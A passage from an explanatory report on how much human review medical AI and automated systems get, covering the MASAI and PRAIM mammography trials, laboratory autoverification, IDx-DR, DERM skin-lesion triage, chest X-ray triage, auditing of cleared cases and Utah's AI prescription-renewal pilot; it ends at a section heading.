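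The radiologists could see the score from the start. For images that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the image without the marks. The researchers told the radiologists to recall women whose images were in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

MASAI was a hybrid because human oversight differed between steps. A woman's result always depended on a radiologist, so the results remained under HITL. The software's score determined whether one or two readers examined each image, and this choice took effect immediately, with nobody approving it. People controlled it only by setting the threshold beforehand.

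Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results for the full trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The interval cancer results in the last row of this table followed in 2026.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
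| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer found) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI support reduced the number of readings by 44.2% and increased the number of cancers found by 29% (95% confidence interval, 9% to 51%), with almost no change in false positives. The researchers did not measure the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated it for the first 80,000 women. They assumed that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour and calculated a saving of 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

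Finding more cancers is not always useful, because some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, which are the least likely to progress. Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40), but this difference could be due to chance.

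Because single reading might have lowered detection, the trial included an interim safety analysis after 80,000 women. The AI group's detection rate was 6.1 per thousand, above the 3 per thousand at which the researchers could have halted the trial.

These results come from one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and the programme already recalled few women by international standards. A programme with less experienced radiologists might not do as well when it removes the second reader.

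### Why interval cancers are the test of missed disease

When a radiologist recalls a woman for suspected cancer, further tests show whether she has it. A woman whose mammogram looks normal has no such tests, so a missed cancer goes undetected until it causes symptoms or appears at a later screening. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

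Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. A new method's detection rate could look excellent because it finds many more slow-growing tumours, even if it still misses the dangerous ones. Counting interval cancers helps to show whether the extra detection is preventing the cases that screening is meant to prevent.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if it caused at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. It narrowly passed, because the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

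Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presented the result as fewer missed cancers. The trial found 11 fewer interval cancers, and fewer of them were large or of an aggressive type, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial supports the narrower claim that halving the readings for most women did not make interval cancers much more common.

Sensitivity, calculated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and much less from the 11 fewer interval cancers.

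Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, but the known total was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Without AI, some of the additional 65 might have been found at the next screening round or later. Others might never have caused symptoms, and chance may also have contributed to the difference. The sensitivity figure includes all of them as successes. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in later rounds.

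Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of reading errors, because many were not visible at the earlier screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). If the same share applied to MASAI's control group, even perfect readers would have prevented only about 29 of its 93 interval cancers.

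### Germany's PRAIM study

In PRAIM, two radiologists read every mammogram and could choose whether to use AI support. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer to report on the images.

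The system, made by the German company Vara, had two functions:

- **Normal tag:** it labelled the least suspicious images "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. This applied to 56.7% of all examinations.
- **Safety net:** if a radiologist judged an image unsuspicious but the AI considered it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist could then change the assessment or keep it.

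Radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be somewhat overstated, since another radiologist also read each image and could have sent some of these cases to the consensus conference anyway. The radiologists kept their original assessment in the other 1,156 cases, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

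After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was similar, at 37.4 per thousand with AI and 38.3 without it. However, more than half of the additional cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per thousand, could be due to chance.

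#### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

The adjustment matters a great deal because nobody randomised the examinations. Radiologists could see the normal tag before they chose a viewer. Some read all the images tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, because the AI viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom and consensus conferences were easier when everyone had made their notes in the same software. This put more of the suspicious images into the control group, which would raise that group's detection rate regardless of how well anyone read.

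The researchers learned of the problem during data collection and replaced their planned analysis. The new analysis gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal. Before this adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per thousand in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. After it, the AI group's rate was slightly lower than the control group's.

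Several further checks supported the adjusted result, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect where none was expected. But adjustment only accounts for differences the researchers recorded, so some bias could remain if radiologists also chose the viewer because of something they noticed in the image. Vara staff were among the researchers, and the study has not yet reported interval cancers. MASAI's randomised comparison is therefore stronger evidence that AI support improves detection, while PRAIM shows that radiologists at many sites, with machines from five manufacturers, could use it in ordinary work.

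### What allocation and alerts each contribute

Changing the number of readers mainly saves labour. In MASAI, it accounts for the 44% reduction in readings, because most women's images were read once instead of twice. Removing a reader cannot by itself help find cancers, so something else must explain the additional cancers detected.

One explanation is that the score changed how radiologists read. In the first 80,000 women, one in 14 images that scored 10 showed a cancer, compared with about one in 1,000 of those that scored lower. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. Showing the scores works against the low prevalence effect for high-risk images but may strengthen it for low-risk ones.

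The marks are the other likely explanation, and MASAI cannot separate their effect from that of the scores. Studies that add an alert without removing a reader help separate the two. In PRAIM, readers found 204 cancers after alerts, or about 0.8 per thousand women in the AI group, which is close to the whole adjusted gain of 1.0 per thousand.

The GEMINI study is a cleaner test because the AI could not have made the first readers less careful. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* describes how two or three people first decided whether to recall a woman without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall her but the AI would have, a panel of senior readers looked again. Cancer detection rose by more than 10 percent, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more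 than 10 percent*.

However, alerts increase reading time. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on an examination with a safety-net alert, compared with 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. To detect more cancers with less work, a programme therefore needs to combine alerts with fewer readings elsewhere, as MASAI did.

The radiologists also dismissed most of the cases that the AI flagged as high risk. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 2,875 in the AI group had a score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 416 of them and found 208 cancers. Automatically recalling everyone with that score would have brought back well over 2,000 more women and frightened many of them.

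### Releasing mammograms that nobody has read

The next step would be to let the AI clear the lowest-risk images by itself. The released images would then get human-on-the-loop (HOTL) review, and the rest would get HITL review. Some other tests already use systems that release results without a reader (see the next section). For mammograms, the evidence comes from simulations and one prospective study in Spain.

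Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM's data to simulate having no radiologist read the images tagged "normal". In the simulation, readings fell by 56.7% and recalls were 15% lower than in the control group. The gain in detection shrank from 17.6% to 16.7%.

The Spanish study, AITIC, compared ordinary double reading with an AI procedure on the same mammograms from 31,301 women in Córdoba. In the AI procedure, the AI cleared images with a Transpara score of 1 to 7, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast*, the AI procedure cleared 19,917 images, reduced readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading.

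It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this met the study's non-inferiority criterion, while OncoDaily reports that it did not. OncoDaily's account fits the figures better, because it gives the permitted relative increase as 5%, and the actual increase was almost 15%.

Radiologists also read the cleared images in the usual way, so the researchers could count the cancers that the AI procedure would have missed, which came to 11. Nine were in women examined by tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several angles, although fewer than half of the women were examined this way.

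#### How many cancers to expect

The three studies allow a rough estimate of how many cancers a programme would release. The Córdoba image counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the reported workload reduction for each type of examination.

| Images that the AI rated lowest risk | Number of images | Cancers found by radiologists | Cancers per 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
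| MASAI, first 80,000 women, scores 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 20 |
| PRAIM, AI group, tagged "normal" | 154,891 | 20 | 13 |
| PRAIM, control group, tagged "normal" | 107,164 | 25 | 23 |
| Córdoba, mammography, scores 1–7 | about 10,800 | 2 | 19 |
| Córdoba, tomosynthesis, scores 1–7 | about 9,100 | 9 | 98 |

For ordinary mammograms, this suggests roughly 13 to 23 cancers per 100,000 released images. Several rows are based on very few cases. MASAI had six cancers, for example, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 43 per 100,000.

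These are also minimum figures, because they include only cancers that radiologists noticed. The two PRAIM rows suggest that readers may miss more when they expect a normal image. Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on images tagged "normal" and found cancer in them about half as often as the control group did. This evidence is weak because the numbers are small and the radiologists chose which viewer to use. However, automation bias would produce this pattern, and laboratory experiments with mammograms have found the same tendency.

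#### The case for release

The main argument for release is that radiologists' time is scarce and reading these images finds few cancers. In MASAI, radiologists read about 5,000 low-risk images for each cancer they found, which would take about 100 hours at 50 images an hour. Double reading, by comparison, needs about 2,300 extra readings to find one more cancer. A programme could reasonably decide that its radiologists would help more women by examining difficult cases or shortening the wait for further tests.

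Having radiologists read low-risk images also harms some women. In PRAIM's AI group, consensus conferences recalled 1,905 women whose images the AI had tagged "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. Releasing those images without a human read would have spared the other 1,885 women a false alarm.

Some women accept this reasoning. *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* examined women's views of different procedures. Those who favoured triage thought human control could mean directing experts to high-risk images. Others wanted proof that the AI was 100% accurate before it made any decision on its own.

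#### The case against release

AI screening that releases low-risk images without a human reading still found more cancers than double reading in the Córdoba study and in the PRAIM simulation, as supporters often point out. That gain comes from AI support on the images that people still read, so a programme can have it and keep one reader for the low-risk images, as MASAI did. Release should therefore be compared with this single reading, which might have found up to 11 more cancers in Córdoba. The decision depends on whether those cancers justify the cost of one reading per low-risk image.

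A safe threshold may also become unsafe when the data or the software changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in England's National Health Service (NHS) without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of* compared two versions of one model and found that the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. Even with an improvement like this, a release limit tested on one version needs testing again on the next.

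If a threshold went wrong, the programme might not notice for years, because interval cancers take that long to appear. Reviewing a small sample of released images may not reveal the problem sooner. If radiologists read one in twenty of 100,000 released images, they would expect to find one cancer in those 5,000 at MASAI's rate, far too few to tell whether the rate had doubled. The programme would need a much larger sample, or regular tests on stored mammograms from women whose later health it already knows.

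Symptoms can also lead to a recall. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, about a quarter of the recalls at scores of 1 to 9 followed symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump. A release rule based only on the image would miss these women, so a person should review any case with reported symptoms, whatever the score.

#### What screening programmes have decided

Recent programme decisions have mostly been about moving from two readers to one. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* reports that new Italian guidelines use AI to choose between single and double reading, and describes this as a first in Europe. In the UK, Times Higher Education reports that the National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the NHS breast screening programme.

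The UK is now running a much larger trial, EDITH, with a planned 660,000 women. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* lists three groups: AI in place of the second reader, AI that decides whether one or two people read each image, and ordinary double reading. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) states that a human expert will still look at every image. EDITH can therefore show whether one reader with AI is enough across a large national programme, but it will not directly test having no human reader.

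## Test results released without a human reader

Automation has gone further in blood testing than in breast screening. In many hospital laboratories, software sends most routine results to the doctor without anyone looking at them first. Regulators have since allowed similar automatic release for a few kinds of medical image, usually when the result looks normal. A person still reviews everything else, so these services are hybrids.

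### Blood tests: release by rule

Autoverification is the automatic release of laboratory results that pass a set of checks. In most systems, the checks are simple rules that laboratory staff write in advance, with no AI involved. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes a system that Zhongshan Hospital in China set up in 2012, with 359 rules for 60 tests:

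| Type of rule | When the software holds the result | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring range | The value is outside what the analyser can measure reliably | 120 |
| Instrument alarm | The analyser reports a problem | 107 |
| Limit check | The value is outside the range set for automatic release | 60 |
| Delta check | The value differs too much from the patient's last result | 60 |
| Critical value | The value could mean that the patient is in danger | 8 |
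| Logic among tests | Two results contradict each other | 4 |

A contradiction might be a direct bilirubin result higher than the total bilirubin, which is impossible because direct bilirubin is part of the total.

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a sequence of checks. The laboratory first measures a quality control sample whose value it already knows. If that measurement is wrong, the software releases nothing automatically. If it is right, the software compares each patient's result with that patient's previous one, applies the range limits, and then checks the results against each other. A result that fails any step goes to a person. The system in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* runs all the rules at once and sends each held result to a specialist with a note of the rule that stopped it.

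The delta check needs a limit on how much a result can change before it is held. Many laboratories use the reference change value, which is the largest difference they would expect from normal biological variation and measurement error. In *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, the laboratory set it at 8.5% for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. That rule would hold a rise from 6.0 to 6.6, a 10% change, but pass a rise from 10.0 to 10.6, a 6% change. A rule that holds any change of more than 0.5 would stop both. The laboratory tried each rule on its past results and found 1,618 patients who passed the first but would have failed the second, so the choice of rule determined whether a person would see those results.

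#### How much laboratories release

The thyroid system reduced manual work and the wait for results. Two other systems released roughly four-fifths of samples. Four versions of the HbA1c system released 78.8% to 83.7%. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, each of four blood-clotting tests passed more than 90% of the time, but only 78.9% of samples passed all four.

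These rates measure saved work but not safety, since a laboratory could release 100% of its results by removing every rule that holds them for review. To judge safety, it needs to know how many released results were wrong and how many held results needed a person's attention.

A laboratory can move from HITL to HOTL by changing a single setting. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes software that marks a report green if it passes every rule and red if it fails one. While technicians still issue the reports, the colours are only advice. Once the laboratory turns on automated reporting, green reports go out without a technician issuing them.

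#### Validation and the laboratory director

Laboratories have to test the release rules before they turn on automatic release. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* require laboratories to check every rule against acceptance criteria set beforehand, and to make sure that the software cannot release patients' results during the test. In the United States, federal regulations make the laboratory director responsible for the quality of testing, including how results are reported. The director is therefore responsible for results that nobody read, and controls them mainly in advance, through the release rules.

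Machine learning could reduce the number of harmless results that rules hold back. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* cites a model for biochemistry tests that passed 89.6% of results and cut invalid reports by nearly 80% compared with a rule-based system. It also cites research on more than 600,000 cases in which machine learning detected mixed-up samples much better than delta checks. But a learned model is harder to validate. Staff can test a range limit by entering one value on each side of it, whereas testing a model that combines many values requires a large set of cases with known answers.

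Laboratories have two advantages in finding errors. Control samples can reveal a faulty analyser even if every patient's result looks plausible, and a doctor who receives a surprising result can usually repeat the test cheaply. Mixed-up samples are harder to detect. The delta check may catch one, but only if the patient has an earlier result. If the wrong person's blood gives an ordinary value, the error could pass every rule.

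### Cervical smears: slides archived unread

In the 1990s, the United States allowed laboratories to leave some cervical smears, which are slides of cells checked for cancer or precancerous changes, unread by a person. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records show that the agency first approved the AutoPap machine on 29 September 1995, to recheck slides after people had read them. Its maker, NeoPath, then applied to use it as the first reader. Citeline's *In Brief* reports that an advisory panel rejected the application in 1996 and that NeoPath returned with data from about 31,500 slides. The FDA approved the new use in 1998. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms in a study at five laboratories.

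According to a copy of the FDA record published by beudamed, a medical device database, the approval allowed AutoPap to mark up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review. The device also selected at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could use it only on conventionally prepared slides that they had not designated "high risk".

The second review could catch human mistakes, but it did not cover the archived slides. An abnormality missed on one of those would probably be found only if a later test or a cancer diagnosis led someone to retrieve the slide. Newer technology does not always reduce human review. Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* describes a later system that picks out suspicious cells on each slide and presents them to a specialist, who makes the diagnosis.

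### Diabetic retinopathy: a result during the visit

Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. Screening can find the damage in time for treatment, but many patients never see an eye specialist. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns a result without a doctor reading the images.

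The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The software checks for retinopathy severe enough to need a specialist, but not for other eye diseases. Patients who test positive need an eye examination, and those who test negative return later for another screening. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, the software gives no result and the clinic has to retake them or refer the patient.

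In the pivotal trial of 900 patients, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It missed about one in eight patients who had the condition and wrongly referred about one in eleven who did not. A specialist can correct a mistaken referral at the first appointment, but a missed case may go undetected until the next screening, or longer if the patient does not return.

#### Performance in ordinary clinics

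Trial results may not carry over to clinics with different cameras, staff and patients. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, compared IDx-DR and another system, RetCAD, with ophthalmologists in Germany. They used photographs taken without pupil-widening eye drops, which is easier for the patient but can produce poorer images. They identify missing and low-quality images as a major obstacle in practice, along with systems that do not suit local needs.

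RetCAD also gives a clinic more control than IDx-DR does. IDx-DR sorts patients into categories, while RetCAD gives a score, and the clinic can choose the score at which it refers a patient. A lower threshold would miss fewer patients with disease but send more healthy ones to specialists. A clinic that changes the threshold would have to test the new setting on its own patients.

#### Whether patients attend follow-up

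The best argument for releasing these results immediately is that patients then seem more likely to attend follow-up appointments. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes RAIDERS, a randomised trial in Rwanda in which AI screening identified 275 of 827 patients as needing a referral. Some of these 275 received the AI's result immediately, while the others received their referral advice later, after a person had graded the images. In the first group, 51.5% attended the follow-up appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), but *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review that combined several studies, found the same pattern and gives the instant result as the most likely reason.

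In this setting, some patients who wait for a human check before their result is released do not come back, and accuracy figures do not measure this loss. The trial does not show that the check itself puts patients off, since a person who graded the images during the visit might achieve the same attendance, although few clinics have someone available to do it. Nearly half of the patients who got an immediate result still did not attend.

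According to *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, most economic studies either assume that AI does not affect attendance or leave attendance out, so they may underestimate AI's value. However, RAIDERS randomised only patients whom the AI had flagged, so it cannot show what happened to patients whose disease the AI missed.

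### Skin lesions: DERM in the NHS

Cancer is a harder case because a wrong "benign" result can delay treatment. In England, NHS hospitals use a system called DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, to assess moles and other skin lesions. It is meant to address the large number of urgent referrals that turn out not to be cancer. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, reports the figures in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). UK dermatology services receive about 1.2 million referrals a year, and 60% of them are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of the urgent referrals turn out to be cancer.

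#### What DERM may discharge

DERM assesses adults whom a GP has referred. Trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies it as one of several types. If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns the most serious. A dermatologist reviews every lesion that DERM labels as cancer or a possible precursor. If the hospital uses DERM autonomously and DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with a letter that explains when to seek help again.

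Many lesions are not eligible for DERM. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), written by the consultancy Edge Health, lists exclusions that include lesions on the palms, soles, genitals or mucous membranes, lesions under a nail, and lesions hidden by hair, scars or tattoos. DERM also cannot assess open sores, lesions too large for the lens or previously biopsied lesions. About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway fall outside its limits, according to company data that NICE cites. Dermatologists assess patients with excluded lesions, along with anyone who does not consent to the use of AI.

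#### The second read

Most hospitals began with a second read: a dermatologist working for Skin Analytics checked every lesion that DERM labelled benign. If the dermatologist disagreed, the case went to one of the hospital's own dermatologists. This is human-in-the-loop (HITL) review because no patient left the pathway until a person had agreed.

NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, adding a second read would raise this to about 98%. The reader would catch about three in five of the cancers that DERM missed.

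A second reader also removes much of the saving. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) studied DERM at two NHS hospitals. NICE reports that second readers in this study overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM had recommended. DERM had detected at least 96% of the cancers, so the great majority of these patients cannot have had cancer. Some of the reversals may still have been useful, because a dermatologist might have wanted a better photograph or noticed another condition that needed treatment. NICE's clinical experts also pointed out that DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion.

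The hospital's dermatologists can also misjudge the cases that DERM sends them. Edge Health found 106 lesions that DERM had labelled as melanoma but the hospital's dermatologists had judged benign from the photographs. Doctors eventually biopsied all 106, but 15 reached biopsy by a slower route.

#### NICE's position

In its draft guidance, NICE recommended only further research. In May 2025, it conditionally recommended DERM for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. Hospitals may use DERM autonomously, but NICE asks for regular monitoring of its accuracy and for a health professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin. NICE left these recommendations unchanged when it last reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

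Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* explains that the company's software automatically sends patients with darker skin to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them. The company puts the share at 2% to 4% of patients. The extra review responds to a lack of data. Company figures showed no missed cancers in these patients, but the numbers are small because fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups.

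For everyone else, NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that hospitals consider starting with a second read. They can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Unlike the staged approach that CIOMS describes for drug safety, this one sets no numerical threshold, so one hospital could meet the condition after a month and another after two years with the same results.

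#### How many cancers DERM misses

Edge Health's analysis covers 33,693 lesions from ten NHS services, including 835 melanomas. DERM labelled 59 of the melanomas as something else. It still rated 19 of these suspicious enough for a dermatologist to review, so 40 would have left the urgent pathway without a second read. Seventeen of those 40 were melanoma in situ, in which the cancer has not grown into deeper layers of skin.

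A newer and larger analysis comes from the company itself. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, report on lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025, and all of them work for Skin Analytics. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* instead covers the first three months of DERM's use at a hospital in North West England. The results are similar:

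| Study | Who carried it out | What DERM had to detect | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England | A consultancy, for NHS England | 835 melanomas | 95% |
| McLauchlan and colleagues | Skin Analytics staff | 1,889 melanomas | 97% |
| *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* | A hospital dermatology department | Skin cancers confirmed in the laboratory | 95.3% |

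In the hospital study, the dermatologists who saw patients in person detected 88.5% of the cancers, fewer than DERM, but they also raised fewer false alarms. When they suspected cancer, they were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 46.5% for DERM. NICE found no evidence that DERM detects fewer cancers than dermatologists do, but noted that neither of the two comparative studies it considered had formally tested for equivalence.

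Edge Health reports that when DERM ruled out melanoma, it was right 99.8% of the time. This measure, the negative predictive value, depends heavily on how rare the disease is. Only 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas, so a system that called every lesion harmless would have been right 97.5% of the time. The share of melanomas detected is a better guide to whether DERM would miss one.

### Normal chest X-rays

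Several companies sell software that can identify normal chest X-rays, and some of it is designed to report them as normal automatically. Automatic reporting is intended only for X-rays that the software classes as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reports all the others.

Early support came from studies of X-rays that radiologists had already reported. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a study of 1,529 patients in which an AI system called ChestLink detected more of the abnormal X-rays than the original reports had. But 72% of the X-rays were abnormal, so the sample was not typical of an outpatient clinic. RSNA reports that in a later Danish study by Plesner and colleagues, AI could have handled more than half of the normal X-rays, or over 20% of all X-rays, with fewer clinically relevant errors than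 radiologists made. Plesner said that hospitals should not adopt it widely before prospective testing.

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a prospective trial at five NHS hospital sites. The trial was "silent", meaning that the AI analysed new X-rays as they came in but had no effect on patients' care. Over 12 months, it analysed 63,083 X-rays from adults and classed 12,422 (20%) as normal. The researchers compared its results with the radiologists' reports, and experts then reviewed the disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses.

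Storey and colleagues report this as a miss rate of 0.05% of all the X-rays. For a patient whose X-ray the AI has cleared, the relevant figure is the share of cleared X-rays with a significant miss, which was 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400. Most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapped with other structures. The true number may be higher, because the comparison could not detect findings that both the AI and the radiologist had missed.

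Storey and colleagues suggest that hospitals could give the cleared X-rays lower priority. A radiologist would still read them, only later, so the reports would remain under HITL. Automatic release would save more time, but it would remove the reading that revealed the 31 misses.

### Finding errors in cases nobody reads

As with mammograms, further tests reveal the mistake when an AI flags a healthy patient, but nobody examines a sick patient it has cleared. The missed case looks like a correct result in the hospital's records, so a hospital that counts only the errors it hears about will overestimate how safe its AI is.

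The studies of DERM largely avoided this problem because people still checked its results. In the company's analysis, a dermatologist read every lesion, including those DERM had classified as benign. A hospital that drops this second read loses its main source of information about missed cancers. Even with a second read, McLauchlan and colleagues had a confirmed outcome for only 77.5% of the lesions, and for benign lesions that nobody biopsied, that outcome was a dermatologist's opinion.

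#### Waiting for patients to return

The simplest way to find missed cancers is to look for patients who come back. Edge Health searched for people who had returned with the same lesion after DERM had assessed it and a dermatologist had discharged them. It found 24 such lesions, 11 of which were cancers at the second visit. The visits were 16 months apart on average. Some lesions may have changed in that time, so not all 11 cancers were necessarily missed at the first visit.

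Sixteen months is a long time for a faulty system to keep discharging people. The search would also miss anyone who went to a different hospital or never returned. One NHS provider planned to text patients six months after discharge to ask whether they were still worried. This could bring some of them back sooner, but it relies on patients noticing that something is wrong. Checking the names of discharged patients against cancer registrations would be more complete, but would still find only cancers that someone had already diagnosed.

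#### Checking a sample

A hospital can find problems sooner if dermatologists read a sample of the lesions that DERM has cleared. Edge Health calculated that a sample of 660 would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the negative predictive value from 99.8% to below 99%. In its simulations, a fall to 98% took 109 days on average to detect with an audit every three months, and 280 days with an audit every six months.

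In Edge Health's data, even a fall from 99.8% to 99% would mean that DERM had mislabelled about 270 of the 835 melanomas instead of 59. At 98%, it would have mislabelled about 550, or two-thirds of them. The proposed audit could therefore detect a very large decline in performance but would probably miss a smaller one. By the same method, a hospital would need to check roughly 5,700 cleared lesions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate had doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%.

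Few hospitals could do this alone, and the extra reading would use up some of the time that autonomous release was supposed to save. Hospitals that use the same version of the software could combine their samples. They could also check more of the lesions that are difficult for DERM, since errors are probably more common there, as long as they also keep a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. Tests on stored images with known outcomes can show whether a new software version is worse than the old one, but not whether there is a problem with a particular clinic's camera or staff.

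A hospital also needs to decide in advance what it will do if an audit finds a problem. Edge Health suggests sampling more often, reviewing past cases or temporarily returning to a second read for every lesion. Second reads protect only future patients. To help patients already discharged, the hospital must have kept their images and a record of which software version cleared them, so that a dermatologist can look again and call back anyone who may have cancer.

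## Prescription renewals in Utah: review withdrawn in stages

In a Utah pilot, an AI system recommends whether patients should keep taking a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. Physicians approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, but the plan is to start checking renewals afterwards instead, and eventually to check only a sample.

The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic offers AI health advice and telehealth visits. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), its 12-month agreement with the state had begun in October, and the first renewals followed in December.

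Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state runs a "regulatory sandbox" in which it can agree not to enforce certain rules while a company tests an AI product. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) restricts Doctronic to the service in its proposal and allows either side to end the arrangement at any time.

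The main argument for the pilot is that people are harmed when they stop taking their medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate of about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States from this cause. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Faster renewals could plausibly help these patients, but the state has not yet shown that they do. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said robust evidence of benefits would have to wait for later phases.

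### One request, step by step

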